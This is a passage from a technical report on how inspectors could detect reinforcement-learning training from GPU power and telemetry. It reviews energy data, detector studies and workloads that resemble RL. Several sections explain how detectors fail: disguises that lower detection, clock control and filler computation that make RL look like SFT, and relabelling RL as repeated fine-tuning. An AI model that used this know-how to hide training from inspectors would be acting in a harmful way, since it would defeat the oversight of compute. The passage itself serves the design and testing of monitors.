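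When clock speeds stay the same, energy use rises with the amount of text. A simple model fitted to 15 past steps of a Nemotron run was used to predict the next three. Including token counts and the length of the longest answer cut the median error from 3.7% to 0.6% for energy and from 5.3% to 0.3% for throughput. The benefit was smaller for Qwen on GB200 chips, where energy predictions hardly improved. An inspector might use such a model to check whether a declared RL run had used a plausible amount of energy. It would be much less useful for finding an undeclared run, because the inspector would not know the token counts.

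### Chips that wait at full clock speed

Lowering clock speeds saved far more energy when generation and training ran on separate chips. The table shows the settings that Sharma and colleagues selected as representative, all of which kept throughput loss below 2%.

| Layout | Chip | Energy saved per training token | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocated | H100 and GB200 | 5–12% | −0.7% to −1.8% |
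| Separate pools, synchronous | H100 | 24–28% | −0.4% to −1.3% |
| Separate pools, synchronous | GB200 | 13–14% | about −0.5% |
| Asynchronous | H100 | 20–22% | −1.8% to +1.5% |
| Asynchronous | GB200 | 8–9% | −1.2% to −1.9% |

Part of the difference comes from waiting, because the governor keeps a pool's clock high even when the pool is idle. EE-RL lowers an idle pool's clock to 345 MHz, which doesn't slow the run because the pool isn't computing anything.

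One set of tests gives a rough measure of this effect. With working clocks fixed at 1,980 MHz, the governor's maximum, Qwen runs with separate pools still used 8% to 13% less energy than under the governor. Colocated runs at the same setting saved no energy and used up to 1.7% more. The savings with separate pools probably came from the lower idle clock, since the working clocks had barely changed.

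The rest of the difference comes from how much slowdown an operator will accept. A colocated Qwen run with both clocks at 1,200 MHz saved almost 27%, but throughput fell by 5.8%. The best run with separate pools, which used 8 chips for generation and 32 for training, saved 28% and lowered throughput by only 0.4%. With so few chips generating, training was probably a small part of each step, so slowing it down added little to the total time.

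Other GPU workloads have the same problem. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) monitored 756 GPUs in a university cluster for 31 days. An L40S GPU drew about 110 W when a program was loaded but doing nothing, compared with 35 W when no program was loaded. They found a similar gap on all six GPU types in the cluster, including the H100. In a separate test, power and clock speed stayed high even after a 34-minute pause.

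Chips in a waiting RL pool should therefore draw less power than working chips and more than empty ones. The GPUs with idle tails in production runs would draw a similar amount. But this power level alone does not indicate RL, because other jobs produce it too. In the university's chatbot-style serving jobs, GPUs with a program loaded spent 61% of their time in this state, compared with 13% in training jobs. To identify RL, a monitor would still have to check whether one pool waits while the other works.

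### Bursts and gaps in smaller runs

A chip can also wait for a service outside the data centre. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on one workstation GPU with a maximum power of 600 W. Power averaged only 200 to 300 W, with brief spikes to 600 W, which the researchers attribute to backward passes.

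The average was low because scoring took up most of the 26-hour run. A larger model on another company's hardware judged each answer against several criteria, with a separate call for each. A meter on the workstation would therefore not measure much of the run's inference.

The run had 1,000 rounds, so each took about 94 seconds on average. The published trace has one power reading every 15 seconds, or about six per round. That is enough to follow a 94-second cycle, but it would usually miss a spike lasting two or three seconds. A counter that accumulates energy, like the one Sharma and colleagues used, would at least include the spike in its total.

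Utilisation traces from a very different experiment show a similar pattern. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six tasks in AI development, such as pre-training a model or building an RL system, and compared their work with systems built by people. They plotted how many GPUs OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol used over time in each of six sessions. Pre-training kept all four GPUs busy most consistently, whereas RL used them in frequent short bursts, between which some or all of them sat idle.

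This is weak evidence about RL itself because each task had one session, and each trace covers the whole session, including the time the agent spent writing and debugging code. The RL task also involved long sequences of commands in a simulated computer, which can leave GPUs idle. Serving 28 models on 16 GPUs in another task produced fragmented activity too, so bursts and gaps don't distinguish RL from inference.

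### Does high energy use indicate training?

In RL, energy use is a poor guide to the number of operations performed. High energy use is therefore an unreliable sign of training, even though training on a token takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass.

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good test because its developers published the energy use of each stage. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured GPU power more than once a second and multiplied GPU energy by about 2.09 to cover the rest of the servers, other equipment and cooling. RL ran asynchronously, with separate pools and in-flight weight updates.

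| Stage | Average power per H100 |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 620–649 W |
| SFT | 560–660 W |
| DPO | 272–361 W |
| RL, generation pool | About 600 W (estimate) |
| RL, training pool | 130–220 W |

In RL, the chips that ran backward passes drew far less power than the chips that generated text, because the training chips spent about 75% of their time waiting for answers. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the published totals imply an average of 212 W per training chip. As an illustration, a chip that drew 80 W while waiting and 600 W while working would have about this average.

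A monitor that classified each chip by its average power could get both pools wrong. It might label the generation pool as training, because 600 W is within the range for SFT, and the training pool as a lightly used inference service. More frequent readings would help identify the training pool by revealing its bursts.

The same model's energy totals contradict the argument even more clearly. The table compares RL with one of the model's two SFT runs.

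| Work | Tokens trained on | GPU-hours | Data-centre energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reasoning examples | 22.1 billion | 9,015 | 12,417 kWh |
| RL, training pool | 18.7 billion | 27,400 | 12,148 kWh |
| RL, generation pool | – | 68,500 | 85,817 kWh |

SFT and the RL training pool used nearly the same energy for similar numbers of tokens. Generation used seven times as much energy as RL training, although based on operation count it should have used only a third as much. If the generators produced about as many tokens as the trainer processed, they used roughly 21 times as much energy per operation.

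The main reason is that generation used little of the chips' arithmetic capacity. On the same assumption, each generation GPU produced about 76 tokens per second. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is about 4.9 trillion operations per second, or 0.5% of what an H100 can do. Memory-bound decoding and long answers probably both contributed. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could reach 32,768.

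The size of this gap is uncertain. The generators may have produced answers that the trainer never used, which would reduce the energy per operation. And every generation total that Morrison and colleagues report works out to 600 W per GPU, which suggests they applied one estimate to all four RL runs. Even at 300 W per GPU, generation would have used about 3.5 times as much energy as RL training.

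In the paper's best-known comparison, which excludes a shared SFT stage, post-training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 98,464 kWh, 17 times as much as post-training the instruction-tuned version. RL generation accounted for 87% of the reasoning model's total. Longer answers and more training steps account for much of the difference between the versions, since the RL trainer processed 33 times as many tokens for the reasoning model.

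An energy limit could therefore flag a large RL run, but chips doing inference would use most of the energy. An inspector who counted only the training pool's energy would miss about 88% of the energy used for RL.

A large share of energy for generation also does not distinguish RL from generate-then-fine-tune. The Olmo developers also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer to create synthetic data for SFT and DPO and to select prompts for RL. At the paper's estimate of 200 W per GPU and the same overheads, this took about 2,030 MWh, more than 20 times the energy of the generation pool in the table. The two figures are not directly comparable because the data served the whole model family and its development. But they show that a developer can use very large amounts of energy for generation without returning new weights to the generator.

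In an RL run with short answers, training could use more energy than generation, as it could well have done in the video task described earlier. The ratio of generation energy to training energy is useful for checking an operator's account of a run, but it has no typical value for RL.

### How clock control changes the trace

EE-RL can choose clock speeds during a run. In synchronous runs, it monitors the first 15 steps under the governor, then tries lower clocks for three steps at a time. In one colocated run, it took until step 77 to settle on 1,830 MHz for generation and 1,425 MHz for training. Early in such a run, power levels would shift repeatedly for reasons unrelated to the model or the data. EE-RL can still adjust the clocks after this search when answer lengths change.

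Over complete runs, including the search, the controller saved 4% to 17% of GPU energy. Operators therefore have a financial reason to use a similar controller, whether or not anyone is monitoring them.

Clock control could make the RL loop harder or easier to detect, depending on the layout. If training draws more power than generation in a colocated run, lowering the clock during training narrows the difference. But the clock then changes at every switch between phases, and a monitor can read its frequency from on-chip counters. With separate synchronous pools, dropping the waiting chips to 345 MHz widens the power gap between working and waiting, so the alternation should be easier to detect.

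In all four asynchronous tests, EE-RL slowed only the training pool, because generation was the bottleneck. Slower training can fill time the chips would otherwise spend waiting, so the power trace would have longer, lower bursts and shorter gaps, and look more like an ordinary SFT run at a reduced clock speed. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether a monitor could still recognise the run.

### Power smoothing for the grid

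Large operators also have a reason to fill the gaps. In pre-training, tens of thousands of GPUs compute at the same time and then exchange data at the same time, so a site's power draw can swing by tens of megawatts. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that most of this variation in one large training job was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Swings at these frequencies can make power lines and generators oscillate and, in the worst case, damage equipment.

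Choukse and colleagues consider three remedies. Software can run extra computation when a GPU's activity falls, firmware on the GPU can impose a minimum power level and limit how fast power changes, and batteries or other storage in the rack can supply or absorb energy. They built a version of the software remedy, Firefly, which fills gaps in GPU activity with matrix multiplications. It could raise power to the chip's rated maximum and slowed the main job by less than 5%.

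Rack storage smooths out power swings before they reach meters further up the supply, but on-chip counters and current probes would still record them. Extra computation and a minimum power level change the GPU's own draw, so they would alter the readings at every measuring point. Extra matrix multiplications could also make a waiting chip look as though it were training.

Smoothing power for the grid would not necessarily remove the RL cycle, because the cycle is much slower than the swings that smoothing is meant to reduce. The paper gives 0.1 to 20 Hz as an example of the range a utility might restrict, whereas a 73-second RL step repeats at 0.014 Hz. Storage sized for fast swings would also run out during a long wait. Covering a 400 W drop takes 200 joules per chip for half a second, but 28,800 joules per chip for the 72-second wait in the earlier example with two pools of four chips.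 If the operator limits only how fast power may change, the edges of each phase would become less sharp but the cycle would remain.

An operator could keep the extra computation running through every wait, but holding the training pool of the Olmo reasoning run at 600 W would have added about 22,000 kWh, or 23% of the energy used for RL. EE-RL saves 4–17% by letting waiting chips slow down, so an operator concerned only with the electricity bill would do the same.

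## Detectors tested on known and simulated workloads

An inspector needs a detector with a known error rate before acting on power and activity readings. Four studies from 2026 tested detectors that distinguish training from other GPU work. Each detector found nearly all undisguised training, but none of the tests included RL. Any claim about how the detectors would respond to an RL run is therefore an inference from how they work and the data they are based on.

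### Classifiers fitted to labelled examples

Rahman and Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine on-chip counters once a second. The counters cover GPU and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. The dataset has 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 are training runs, 352 are inference runs, and the other 185 include scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

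The software cuts each recording into windows and computes 166 features for each window. Some features describe the level of a counter, such as average power. Others describe change over time, such as how regularly power rises and falls, or how much of the window the chip spends idle. A random forest then labels the window by combining the outputs of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features.

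With 30-second windows, the classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and mislabelled 3.1% of other work as training. Testing it on kinds of workload it has not seen is harder and a better guide to how it would handle RL. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one undisguised workload at a time, average accuracy was 97.6%. This figure still may not carry over to RL, because when they left out a fine-tuning job, the data still included other fine-tuning jobs.

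In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe that an inspector could own around the supply cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second: 510 of training and 170 of inference, across 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 250 of non-AI work. One random forest separates AI work from non-AI work, and a second separates training from inference. On models left out of the fit, the labels were 97% accurate, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

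The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy, whereas the update probably spends most of its time moving data to and from memory. During an update, the supply current fluctuates less and at different frequencies. The phases differ most below 200 Hz, so the very high sampling rate was unnecessary, and accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 samples a second.

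### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson tested a signature check that learns only from recordings of the work an operator has declared and flags anything that looks different, so it doesn't need examples of training as both classifiers do. Kimpson ran a small language model with 168 million parameters on one H200 and recorded the GPU's supply current for 23.4 hours over 62 runs. The declared work the check learned from was decode, prefill and idle.

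It uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random until each window is isolated. Unusual windows take few splits to isolate and get high scores. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows. On a separate day of recordings, it flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when the check flagged three of five successive windows. The recordings contained 188 complete episodes in which training interrupted inference for 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Less than half an hour of that was decode, so the false-alarm rate for a busy inference service could be as high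 as six an hour.

Those recordings are the closest to colocated RL in the four studies, because one chip alternates between inference and training. But the design doesn't feed the generated text into training or return new weights to the generator.

An alarm from this check means only that the work is undeclared. Training and non-AI work received overlapping scores, so a higher score is not evidence of training. The check also flagged every window of a run that computed weight updates and then discarded them.

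### Following a cadence at the facility meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, placed the sensor farther out, at the facility's power supply. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one with a dominant job, either training or inference, and eight small training and fine-tuning runs in the background.

The detector looks for the power swings that large synchronous training runs produce about once a second. It searches between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz rather than at one fixed frequency because slow chips, heat and network congestion change the pace of a real run.

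Instead, the detector divides a 300-second trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the power of the fluctuations at each frequency in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

V = (1/n) · max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here n is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the 0.0625 Hz-wide frequency band that the path occupies in frame j. L is the logarithm of the power in that band divided by the median for the frame. The second sum penalizes jumps between bands. A training cadence scores high because it stands out in frame after frame and moves slowly enough for the path to follow. Inference power also fluctuates, but without a steady rhythm. One simulated inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

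With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tracker found at least 96% of undisguised training runs. A modest meter would be enough if it samples at least twice a second and averages over no more than half a second. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with real traces. False alarms could therefore be more common at a real facility, especially since some harmless workloads have a similar rhythm to training.

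Deliberately disguising workloads lowered detection in three of the four studies. For classifiers already fitted to other disguises, detection fell to 42.6% in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case and to 48–88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's study. The facility tracker's detection fell to 27% of five-minute windows. Kimpson's check still flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under the five disguises it was tested against.

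### What the test data leave out

The three hardware studies list no RL runs among their workloads, and the simulation includes none either. The labels "training" and "inference" also mean different things in each study.

| Study | Inference | Training | Length of one window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Language, image and speech models | Supervised training, full fine-tuning, LoRA | 5 to 120 s |
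| Gargiulo and Kulp | Forward passes over 512-token texts, without decode | Full fine-tuning, LoRA, gradient accumulation | 5 s |
| Kimpson | Decode and prefill of one small model | Full fine-tuning, LoRA | 5 s |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | Simulated serving | Simulated training and fine-tuning | 300 s |

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings leave a serious gap for this purpose, since decode usually takes up most of an RL step. Rahman and Tajdari include language models that generate text, but they list serving many users at once among the workloads they did not test. Their recordings are also short, averaging less than three minutes each (1,404 runs in about 65 hours). A recording of that length would cover about two of the 73-second steps in the run described earlier, and only a small part of a 40-minute step.

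No published telemetry classifier appears to have an RL class. *Minos* (2026), which classifies GPU workloads on supercomputers by power and utilisation, includes training and inference with Llama models but no RL. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou and colleagues plotted a single RL session, which is far too little data to fit or test a classifier.

Monfared and colleagues, in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested a different kind of measurement, for cases where the inspector trusts neither the chip nor its host computer. The inspector sends the GPU a timed puzzle, which takes longer to solve if the chip is busy. Some puzzles compete with a model for the matrix-multiplication units and others for the general-purpose ones. In another test, the inspector stores 60 GB of random data in an H100's memory and later requests a calculation on it. The answer took over 350 milliseconds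 longer when the data had moved to the host computer's memory. Some of the data has to move there when a very large model needs the space on the GPU.

Rahman and Tajdari cite Monfared and colleagues' paper as a study of detecting training, but its experiments tested the probes only on otherwise idle chips and alongside language-model inference. The paper reports no false-alarm or missed-detection rates. Repeated matrix puzzles could in principle track a colocated RL run as it switches between generation and training, if training slows the puzzles more than decoding does. The memory test would probably help less, because generation and training can both fill the chip's memory.

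Ansari warns that classifiers can separate training from inference only while the two have distinct signatures, and that the signatures may not stay distinct as training and inference architectures converge. Even if they did, RL would still be a problem for these classifiers because an RL run includes both training and inference.

### What one window would show

A classifier with the labels "training", "inference" and "non-AI" has no label for RL. At best, it would label each phase of an RL run correctly.

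The earlier estimate for a 7B model on eight H200s divides a 72-second step into 36 seconds of generation, 9 seconds for the log-probability pass and 27 seconds of training. The measured step took 73 seconds, which is close enough to use the same breakdown. A five-second window would usually fall within one phase, while a 30-second window would usually contain parts of two or three. The table gives the share of windows that fall within a single phase, assuming that a 40-minute step has the same proportions.

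| Window | Step of about 73 s | Step of 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 79% | 99% |
| 30 s | 8% | 96% |
| 120 s | None | 85% |
| 300 s | None | 63% |

Window length made little difference in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% from 15 to 120 seconds. That stability probably depends on each workload doing much the same thing throughout. With a 73-second RL step, a longer window would mix decode and training, and the label might depend on which took up more of the window. The tests don't show which label such a window would receive.

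Even a single phase may be hard to label. The log-probability pass, for example, resembles prefill. Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 non-training workload configurations on an H100 and found that 101 had an arithmetic intensity in the same range as training, with some prefill workloads among the closest matches. They concluded that a classifier also needs to use changes over time.

Kimpson found a similar problem after fitting random forests to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. A forest fitted to ordinary recordings labelled 2.4% of Kimpson's prefill windows as training. A second forest, also fitted to recordings of disguised training, labelled all of them as training. Neither forest mislabelled any decode windows. In an RL trace, the second forest might therefore label 9 seconds more of each step as training than the first.

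Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made contains at least one complete optimizer update. Kimpson counted a window as training only if it held a complete training step, from the forward pass to the update. If an RL run made one update in 27 seconds, no five-second window would contain a complete step. If it made eight updates in that time, each taking about 3.4 seconds, roughly half of the windows within the training phase would contain one. A detector might still recognise backward passes without an update, but neither study reports how often.

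Energy could also mislead a classifier. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy-based features to become more important, but in the Olmo reasoning run the generators used far more energy than the training pool. In the version Rahman and Tajdari propose for deployment, the final stage avoids part of this risk by ignoring absolute power levels.

### Slow steps and the facility tracker

A 73-second step repeats at about 0.014 Hz, less than one-twentieth of the lowest frequency the facility tracker searches. The tracker is also designed to ignore slow changes in total power, because it compares each frequency with the median for the same 16-second frame. It would therefore treat the rise and fall in power between generation and training as a change in the background level.

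Kimpson, Baker and Graham note that an inspector could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. At 0.3 Hz, a 16-second frame contains 4.8 cycles. To contain the same number of cycles, frames for a 73-second step must last about six minutes, and 36 overlapping frames would cover 1.8 hours. A 40-minute step needs 3.2-hour frames and a record of about two and a half days. Real RL runs can last that long, and the meter could sample much less often. However, cooling and customer demand also change over such periods, and nobody has measured how many false alarms these changes would cause.

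The updates inside each training phase might be easier to find. If the chips exchange gradients after every update, eight updates in 27 seconds would produce a cadence of 0.30 Hz, at the edge of the search band, and sixteen would produce one of 0.59 Hz. But training takes up only about 37% of the step, so most frames in a five-minute trace would contain little or no training. The tracker averages over all frames, which would lower the score.

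This tracker might detect asynchronous RL. Kimpson, Baker and Graham exclude training that abandons synchronous iterations, but in asynchronous RL the chips in the training pool usually still compute and exchange gradients together. Only their connection to the generators is asynchronous. The tracker would have to distinguish the training pool's rhythm from the much larger generation load. In Reflection AI's largest jobs, about 18% of the GPUs were in the training pool.

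The simulation gives some reason for optimism, because the tracker detected every trace even when the dominant run drew only 20% of peak workload power. But smaller training and fine-tuning runs drew the rest of the power, whereas in RL, generation would draw it. The simulated run also trained continuously, while an RL training pool may spend most of its time waiting.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested three other decision rules, each fitted to distinguish training from inference, on one irregular run in which the cadence drifted and the timing of iterations slipped. The rules detected 47%, 59% and 100% of the traces. These results are probably a better guide to how detectors would handle irregular RL updates than the results for steady training. A detection would establish only a training-like rhythm, which permitted fine-tuning also produces.

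### A second stage that reads the sequence

A two-stage detector could use the existing classifiers to identify RL without having to recognize it from any single window. The first stage would label each chip in each window as inference, training or idle. The second would look for repetition in those labels across all the chips in a job. None of the four studies tests such a detector.

For a colocated run, the calculation could be simple. Let x(t) be the share of the job's chips labelled "training" at time t, and let r(d) be the correlation between x(t) and x(t + d) over the whole record. In the 73-second example, x would stay near 0 for about 45 seconds and near 1 for 27 seconds, so r would peak at delays of 73 seconds, 146 seconds and so on. In a generate-then-fine-tune run, x would rise once, so r would have no repeated peaks.

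Kimpson's monitor might produce this pattern without a separate classifier. If it accepted inference and idle but not training, its alarm would start a few seconds into each training phase and end after generation resumed, so the alarms would recur every 73 seconds. This assumes that the monitor can detect the larger model's training phase, including in any windows that don't contain a complete update.

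| Workload | Labels across the job |
|---|---|
| Colocated synchronous RL | All chips alternate between inference and training, many times |
| RL on two pools that wait for each other | One pool alternates between inference and idle, the other between idle and training |
| Asynchronous RL | One pool stays on inference; the other trains, with or without gaps |
| Generate-then-fine-tune | Inference changes to training once |
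| SFT | Training throughout |

At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.1%, a chip running only inference for a day would receive about 88 false "training" labels in 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. Combining results from eight chips would help if their errors were independent, but chips running the same software are likely to produce the same errors together. Errors separated by a regular delay would be less likely than single errors, although a scheduled job that triggers the same mistake each time could still produce them.

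The current probe could also provide the timing of optimizer updates. It responds only above 34 Hz, so it cannot measure slow changes in current directly, but software can track the strength of the faster fluctuations over time. In Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings, an update came at least once every five seconds. RL with one update per step would have updates 73 seconds apart, with decode in between. SFT can also have widely spaced updates if it accumulates gradients, but it runs forward and backward passes between them.

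For asynchronous RL, labels would add little, because neither pool has to change its activity. The second stage would have to rely on network counters between the pools, or on slowdowns that pass from one pool to the other.

The inspector also needs to know which chips belong to the same job. If records from serving a chatbot were mixed with records from an unrelated fine-tuning job, the combined records could resemble an asynchronous RL run. A cloud provider can group chips by customer, but an inspector at a developer's own data centre might have to rely on the operator's list or infer the groups from network traffic.

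Reveal, a system described in *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025), is a precedent for comparing windows across machines. It is designed to detect performance faults without access to the customer's software. It collects about 150 kinds of measurement on each host, uses less than 1.5% of the processor's time, and compares unusual windows between hosts. When two hosts fine-tuned a DeepSeek model together, their unusual windows did not always coincide, so an RL detector would have to allow for similar differences in timing. Reveal's results concern faults, so they don't show that the comparison would identify a workload.

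### Data that would test it

The most useful experiment would run RL and generate-then-fine-tune jobs with the same model, chips, prompts and number of tokens. Both jobs would contain the same phases in similar amounts, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising a backward pass. The experiment should test detectors on colocated, disaggregated and asynchronous RL separately, because an average could hide complete failure on one of them.

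Ordinary SFT, inference, and fine-tuning that pauses to evaluate the model would also belong in the test. Kimpson's dataset already has some fine-tuning runs with checkpoint evaluation, which would be a good challenge for a second stage because they alternate between training and inference without using the evaluated answers as training data.

The RL software should record when each phase starts and ends and when each generator loads new weights. Researchers would need those times to tell whether the first stage had mislabelled a window or the second stage had misread the sequence. The sensors should cover every chip and the links between pools, and their clocks should be synchronised. One reading per second would be enough for most steps, but not for short weight transfers.

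The recordings would have to be much longer than those in the existing datasets. Ten repetitions of a 73-second step take about 12 minutes, while ten of a 40-minute step take almost seven hours. A detector might need more or fewer than ten, depending on how much the steps vary.

Realistic answer lengths matter too, since they determine much of that variation. They could come from PolyTrace, the workload dataset that Zhou and colleagues introduced in *RL in the Wild*. It covers seven RL tasks, three of them from large-scale model development, and each record gives the training step, the task type, and the input and output lengths. A researcher could make a model generate outputs of those lengths on chips with sensors, then run the training phase. Putting the same lengths into one long queue would create the generation half of the comparison case. PolyTrace has no power or utilisation readings,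 so it can't test a detector by itself.

A cheaper first experiment could join existing recordings of inference and training, such as those published by Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson, into artificial cycles. This would show whether the second stage works despite the first stage's errors. However, the joined recordings would lack the real switches between phases, the decline in activity as generation finishes, and the transfer of updated weights back to the inference hardware.

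Each RL run should go entirely into either the fitting set or the test set. Steps from one run resemble each other, so splitting them across both sets would make the detector look better than it is. At least one test should use RL software absent from the fitting data. Otherwise, the detector might learn how verl moves its optimizer state and fail on a system such as Miles.

### When training is declared work

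A rule that banned RL but allowed inference and SFT would undermine the signature check in its present form. The operator would declare inference and SFT, so the check would have to be trained on recordings of both. An RL run consists mostly of the same phases, so nearly every window could pass as declared work. Loading new weights at each step might produce a few unfamiliar windows, but perhaps too few to trigger an alarm.

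Kimpson found a related failure when the reference recordings included a small amount of training. When training made up 7% of the windows used for the fit, the check flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run, though it still flagged all of a LoRA run. In the 73-second RL example, training takes up more than a third of the step.

The same problem would arise if RL itself were permitted and the operator declared it, because a reference that included the RL run's training phases might also accept an undeclared fine-tuning job on the same chips. The facility tracker has a similar limit. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note that it would detect permitted training, and that identifying which run caused the signal would require measuring total energy. Those measurements only weakly bound the amount of computation when an operator is trying to deceive the inspector.

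The recordings could also become outdated. In a small side experiment, Kimpson fitted references to about four minutes of decode from one day, and they flagged an average of 29% of decode from other days. Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions. A declared RL run might also need recordings from early and late in training, because the model's answers can become much longer.

For declared RL, the inspector could instead check the schedule. The operator would state when each step started, which chips generated and which trained, and how many tokens they processed. The second stage could then compare those times with the observed labels. The inspector could easily question training on a chip that was supposed to be generating. Extra work inside a declared training phase would be harder to find, but an inspector who could verify the token counts might detect it with an energy model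 like the one Sharma and colleagues built.

Kimpson recommends testing a monitor with known prohibited work that looks as similar as possible to permitted work. Under a ban on RL, an inspector could run a short RL job and a matched generate-then-fine-tune job on the monitored chips. The monitor should raise an alarm only for the RL job.

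## Workloads that look like RL, and RL that does not

A monitor that passed this test could still misclassify other workloads. Some training methods that few people would call RL send new weights back to a generator at every step, while some RL methods do so only a few times or never. An inspector would need to know which of the four candidate marks (alternation, weight return, timing dependence and batch drain) each method produces, and how much model quality an operator would lose by avoiding those marks.

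### A teacher in place of the reward

On-policy distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model on the student's own outputs. The student generates answers, as in RL, and the teacher then processes them. At each position, the software compares the probabilities the two models assign to the most likely next tokens, and the update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and the method doesn't check whether an answer is correct.

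*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared on-policy distillation with GRPO using the same software and a server with eight H200 chips. In the standard set-up, both methods ran for 200 steps, each generating eight answers to each of 64 prompts and then making an update. Distillation needs answers from the current student, so new weights return to the generator at every step, as in GRPO. Because one server does both jobs, the chips should also alternate between generation and training and run short of work as the last answers finish, although the paper gives no utilisation traces.

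The main physical difference is an extra forward pass. GRPO takes about 10N operations per token here, where N is the number of weights in the student. Distillation takes

10N + 2T

where T is the number of weights in the teacher. If the two models are the same size, the total is 12N, which is also what GRPO takes when it uses a reference model. The work is of the same kind too, because a teacher and a reference model both read the finished answers once.

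RL software reflects this similarity. Tang describes running distillation in SkyRL, an open-source RL framework, by replacing the reference model with the teacher and changing the reward and loss. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a version for the Miles framework that lets users train on the teacher's guidance alone or combine it with GRPO-style rewards. A power trace would probably not show which option they chose.

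A much larger teacher would be easier to detect. With a student of 1.7 billion weights and a teacher of 32 billion, the total rises from 17 billion to 81 billion operations per token, and the teacher accounts for nearly four fifths of it. But a large judge model in ordinary RL could produce a similar phase.

A teacher on separate chips might also be detectable from network traffic, because it has to send probabilities to the training software. For the two million tokens in the earlier example, probabilities for a 150,000-token vocabulary would take about 0.6 TB per step at two bytes each. Engineers already avoid transfers this large. LMSYS added a sparse method to Miles, and Liu and colleagues compare only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position, which would take about 66 MB.

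The teacher strongly affects what the student learns. With external teachers, such as larger finished models, distillation generally reached lower accuracy than GRPO for the same number of operations. The students' answers also grew until they hit the length limit. Many answers would then stop at about the same time, so batch drain would probably be short.

Distillation worked much better when the teacher was a copy of the student already trained with GRPO. On mathematics, GRPO took 10.1 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach 33.9% accuracy. Distillation brought a fresh copy of the student to that level with 1.62 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.2 × 10¹⁸ with one answer per prompt instead of eight. The distillation figures exclude the operations used to train the teacher with GRPO.

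Using both RL and distillation makes sense when a developer wants to merge specialist models. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each subject with GRPO, then distilled them all into one student. Merging added 5.2% to the operations used to train the specialists for two subjects, and 8.0% for four. For two subjects, the whole process matched GRPO on the combined data with 42% fewer operations. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use similar recipes, so an inspector of a large developer should expect to find distillation alongside RL. Distillation would leave the same marks as RL, but probably with fewer cycles.

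### Repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning

A single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) fits the comparison case, but repeated rounds form a loop between generation and training. In Chaudhry's three-round experiment, each round generated 4,672 answers and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. This closed 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. The run made 1,963 updates, or about 650 per round. The first round generated answers with the model before fine-tuning, so the generator received new weights only twice.

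A monitor would record three long stretches of generation, each followed by a long stretch of training. This pattern is hard to distinguish from ordinary model development, in which a team may use one version of a model to generate training data for the next. If the same method used hundreds of short rounds, however, it would produce all four marks as clearly as GRPO does.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO effectively reduces to repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning. One reason is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame, so it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. According to Chaudhry, the paper also found that repeated fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers performed about as well as GRPO.

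Chaudhry's results are less favourable to fine-tuning, but differences between the experiments could explain this. The methods that matched GRPO sampled from the current policy at every iteration, and the RAFT study drew on about 860,000 problems. Chaudhry used at most 100 prompts and refreshed the generator far less often. Frequent rounds of RFT might therefore match GRPO on this task too.

This is a problem for a rule that bans RL and permits SFT, because an operator could describe the whole run as SFT. If the rounds were frequent, the run's hardware signature would still resemble that of GRPO.

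### Training that stops for evaluation

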